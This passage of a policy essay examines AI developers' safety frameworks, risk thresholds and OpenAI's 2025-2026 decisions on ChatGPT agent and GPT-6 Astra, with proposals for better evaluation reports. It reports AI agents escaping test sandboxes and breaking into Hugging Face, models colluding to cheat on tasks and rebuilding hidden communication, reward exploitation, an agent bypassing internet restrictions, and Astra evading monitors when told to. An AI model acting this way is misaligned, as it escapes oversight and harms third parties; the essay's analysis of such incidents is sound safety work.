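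This works only if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe", and companies often wrote only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause in development.

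Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are partly to be expected in a young field. Their scores also cover only what companies wrote, not what companies did. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so inexperience does not fully explain the low scores.

Google DeepMind has come closer than most to defining a threshold by risk. One of its thresholds for biological and similar weapons refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Additional expected harm is the right quantity for a decision, but no model test measures it directly. Someone still has to estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how many would succeed, as Righetti did for epidemics.

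A threshold also gives little protection if the company can move it after seeing a result. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A company can have good reasons for a change, for example if a test is much easier than the task it stands for. Outsiders can judge those reasons only if the company publishes them.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause prevents less harm if a competitor would soon release an equally dangerous model. But a company under commercial pressure can easily underestimate how much harm a pause would still prevent. Stelling and colleagues had warned that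 standards could fall across the industry if companies measured risk relative to each other.

Four months later, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In the policy METR described in 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold was the ability to "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. Mythos 5 might have crossed that threshold, but the wording of the card and the policy differs too much for an outsider to be sure.

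### What "cannot rule out" leaves unsaid

Tests often don't show clearly whether a model has a dangerous capability. A developer may then apply safeguards because it cannot rule the capability out. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the model is safe, but it doesn't establish how likely the capability is or how sure the developer would have to be to rule it out.

Whether this is a good rule depends on what the developer does next. Righetti's central estimate of the added harm was about $100 billion a year. Suppose, as before, that a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent half of it. If q is the probability that a model has the capability, the safeguard is worth its cost when

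q × 0.5 × $100 billion > $50 million,

or when q is above 0.1%. The developer should therefore apply the safeguard unless it is at least 99.9% sure that the model lacks the capability. At the bottom of Righetti's range, where the added harm is $10 billion, it would still have to be 99% sure.

Withholding the model is worthwhile only if q is above 60%, assuming the model would bring the public $60 billion a year in benefits and withholding it would prevent all $100 billion of the added harm. A developer that merely can't rule out the capability has a good reason to add the safeguard, but not to withhold the model.

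Read strictly, the rule would apply to every model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one, because someone might later find a way to make the same model perform better. In one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and 100% with several.

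A failed test can greatly lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous, although Barnett and Thiergart are right that it can't prove the model safe. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, note that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. Suppose a developer estimates a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability would fail an easy version of the task 5% of the time, and a model without it would fail 95% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the capability drops to about 1.3%. The developer would still need any safeguard required above a 0.1% chance, but could omit one required only above 5%.

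### OpenAI's decisions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence about biology in 2025 and about cybersecurity in 2026. It did not attach a probability of harm to any of the decisions in the table.

| Decision | What tests had shown | What OpenAI did | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent treated as High in biology, July 2025 | Small gains on earlier models, with mixed results against experts | Released it with the safeguards for High models | Earlier models close to the threshold |
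| Critical capability not ruled out for Astra, 7 August 2026 | Large gains in cybersecurity | Paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | A breach by other OpenAI models in July |
| Pause in training, announced 18 August 2026 | The early Astra results, and earlier signs of models leaving test environments | Stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest run | The July breach and the Astra results |
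| Astra designated Critical, 1 September 2026 | New attacks on well-defended software | Prepared to release it with restricted cyber abilities | Three more weeks of tests |

ChatGPT agent can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said the company would treat its biological capability as High as a precaution. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored above the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs but did not beat their consensus answers. It did worse than the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

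OpenAI's main argument was that small improvements add up. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and a company that compares each model only with the last one could cross a threshold without seeing a large change. If each release raised novices' chance of success by 2 percentage points, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would add 20 points.

The decision didn't follow a frightening event, and outside experts welcomed it. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

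The laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit to novices from the leading models of the time. Calling OpenAI's decision a mistake for that reason would be outcome bias, because the company didn't have the result when it decided. The trial was also too small to rule out substantial uplift. But it raises the question of what evidence would be enough to relax the safeguards. OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for its next major model, GPT-5, and a company that has already applied safeguards may feel little pressure to find out whether it needs them.

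A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra had.

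OpenAI temporarily restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a risk, and collected better evidence in the meantime. It could have lifted the restrictions if that evidence had been reassuring. Restricting work on these grounds is easiest to defend when the precaution is reversible and the company is actively trying to resolve the uncertainty.

OpenAI then judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a group of testers. It supported this judgement with figures that are easy to mistake for probabilities of harm. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra. Real attempts aren't independent,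 and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so the actual chance could be much lower.

### Why OpenAI paused training

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped from the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Astra was not involved.

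OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused for two weeks some training of models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face incident and the early results for Astra as reasons.

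OpenAI had considerable evidence of danger before July. It had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February, so it knew they could contribute to serious attacks. It also had signs that models were breaking the rules of their tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier episode in which models in training worked together to cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt their means of communication within days.

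OpenAI may have paused because the incident gave it new evidence. Before July, the company knew that models could leave a test environment. It then learned that they could go on to break into another company without its staff noticing, which Fortune (2026) lists among the main findings of OpenAI's technical report. That is a good reason to have less confidence in the controls on every similar run. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so it had a specific problem to fix during a pause.

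The other explanation is that the incident made existing evidence harder to ignore. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An escape with no visible victim is easy to treat as a technical fault, but customers, journalists and legislators can all understand a break-in at a named company. A break-in also brings the kind of blame that can make officials overprotect against frightening attacks.

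The evaluations continued after the warnings in May and June, so those warnings alone were not enough to stop them. OpenAI took its first step, stopping the research runs, before it had the Astra results of early August, so those results can't explain that decision. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, it knew about both the incident and the Astra results, and the dates alone can't establish how much each influenced the pause. Some of the restrictions on Astra would probably have come anyway, because OpenAI had promised to apply safeguards during the development of any Critical model.

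Both explanations are probably partly right, but the second is hard to dismiss. Stopping one evaluation for a few days in June would have been a minor disruption compared with a break-in, so even a small chance of a serious escape would have justified it. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, and it depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of what the company knew in May and June comes mostly from the company itself.

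OpenAI's thresholds were also of limited use in May because they concerned what a model could do, not whether it would stay within its instructions. The framework covered biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It had no threshold for an agent leaving its test environment, so staff had no published rule for when to stop. OpenAI has since accepted that it needs an approach beyond the framework.

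OpenAI has also adopted a more specific rule for when its monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is another version of "cannot rule out", but it sets a time limit and calls for a pause that causes little disruption and can be reversed. The monitoring is a bigger burden, since OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

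In late September OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. If the first account is right, OpenAI responded within days to a kind of warning that it had not acted on for weeks in the spring.

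### What governments have required

Governments have mostly asked developers to test their models and publish their policies, and have left decisions about individual models to the developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could reward vague commitments, because a company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise.

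Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models' systemic risks. A code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance asks them to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This should make it harder for developers to raise a threshold to just above the latest result.

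EU regulators must also keep their demands proportionate. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, explain how this could apply to evaluations. A regulator should require a test only if it provides useful information about a risk, no cheaper test would be as informative, and the burden is not excessive. They suggest starting with cheap tests that a dangerous model should pass easily, and moving to realistic, expensive ones if the model does well.

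This is sensible as long as people remember what the less burdensome tests can show. In one cybersecurity test that Mougan and colleagues discuss, evaluators point the model to the part of the program that contains the flaw. Failure is then reassuring, but success is only weak evidence of danger, because a real attacker would have to find the flaw first. A news report that the model "found and exploited" a flaw would leave out the evaluators' help. Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good method for weighing the information from a test against its burden. One place to start is to ask whether any plausible result would change the decision.

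The EU's rules may also not cover models that developers use only internally. The Next Web reports that European reporting requirements may not apply to the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. California's law does require frameworks to cover internal use.

The US government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a nonbinding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Outside auditors could still make evaluation results harder to ignore if they can publish their disagreements with the companies they audit.

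Progress has been slower on a less dramatic safeguard, the screening of synthetic DNA orders. CSIS notes that an update to the US government's screening framework, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later. Mandatory screening was one of the two safeguards that the biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 expected to remove most of the added risk. The delay may have ordinary bureaucratic causes, but one would also expect this kind of neglect when no recent incident has made a measure urgent.

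### Do the reports support their conclusions?

Stein-Perlman, who writes the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers published strong test results and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that claim. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, matched or beat experts on most of the biology tests the company reported. OpenAI concluded that o3 was still below the High threshold, but did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind gave scores on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human scores.

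Stein-Perlman also thought that companies underestimated their models' abilities by testing them badly. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. He says he chose his examples deliberately, so they don't show how common the problem was. But he asked only that companies explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

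OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses part of this criticism for biology by giving an "indicative threshold" for each of the tests below, so readers can see which scores would have concerned OpenAI more.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% |
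| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct |
| Predicting the effects of changes to a protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which cells certain coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The first three tests concern help for novices, and the last two concern the Critical level, where a model could help an expert create a new threat. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on the thresholds for the last two, but calls those thresholds preliminary. It also discloses that Astra falls above or below the threshold for practical knowledge depending on how refusals are treated. Readers can now dispute these numbers, which was hardly possible in 2025. But thresholds for individual tests don't determine what should happen when their results conflict, or show how much a score above a threshold raises the chance of an epidemic.

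The cybersecurity results led to the more important decision, but they have no comparable thresholds. OpenAI relied heavily on demonstrations by its own experts. In one, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. Astra also broke into a well-defended operating system. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 other challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

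One success is enough to show that a model can do something, so the demonstrations are good evidence of what Astra can do. They are weaker evidence that it meets the "many" in OpenAI's definition, which depends on how many systems Astra attempted and how many it broke into. It is also unclear why OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat hardened software when Irregular did not, though they may have meant different things by "hardened". The designation may well be right, but the gap Stein-Perlman found between results and conclusions in claims of safety can also appear in a finding of danger.

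Evidence about Astra's behaviour raises a similar problem. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of runs. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 runs without an attempt, or 0.3% after 1,000. Even many runs would cover only situations like the test. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. It had also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to try.

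### What a report should state

CSIS recommends that evaluators specify the harm that concerns them, who might cause it, what those people can already do, which obstacle the model removes and which obstacles remain. Evaluators should also consider whether the same capability helps defenders. This would connect a test score to a threat model. The developer would also have to give its probabilities and say what would change its assessment, so that someone could check the decision later. The table shows what a short report on an imaginary model could contain.

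| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Harm and people concerned | An epidemic started by science graduates with no laboratory experience |
| Step that the test measures | Laboratory work, but not obtaining materials or avoiding detection |
| Result | 9 of 60 people succeeded with the model and 4 of 60 without it |
| Capability threshold | The model raises novices' success by at least 10 percentage points |
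| Probability that the model has crossed it | 40%, with individual experts between 15% and 70% |
| Probability above which the safeguard is worth its cost | 1% |
| Decision | Release the model with the safeguard |
| Evidence that would end the safeguard | A trial large enough to bring the probability below 1% |
| Forecast to check within six months | A 20% chance that outside testers find a reliable way round the safeguard |

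In this example, the experts can disagree widely without changing the decision, because they all put the probability far above 1%. Someone who thinks the safeguard is a mistake can see that they would have to dispute its cost, the harm it prevents or the 1% threshold.

The forecast in the last row would help outsiders check a developer's estimates without waiting for an epidemic. After a few dozen reports, they could compare these forecasts with what happened and see whether the developer tends to be too confident. Some of the evidence has to stay secret, and OpenAI's public summary of Astra's safeguards omits details that could help attackers. But an attacker would learn little from the probabilities, the threshold or the conditions for reversing the decision, so a developer could usually publish them.
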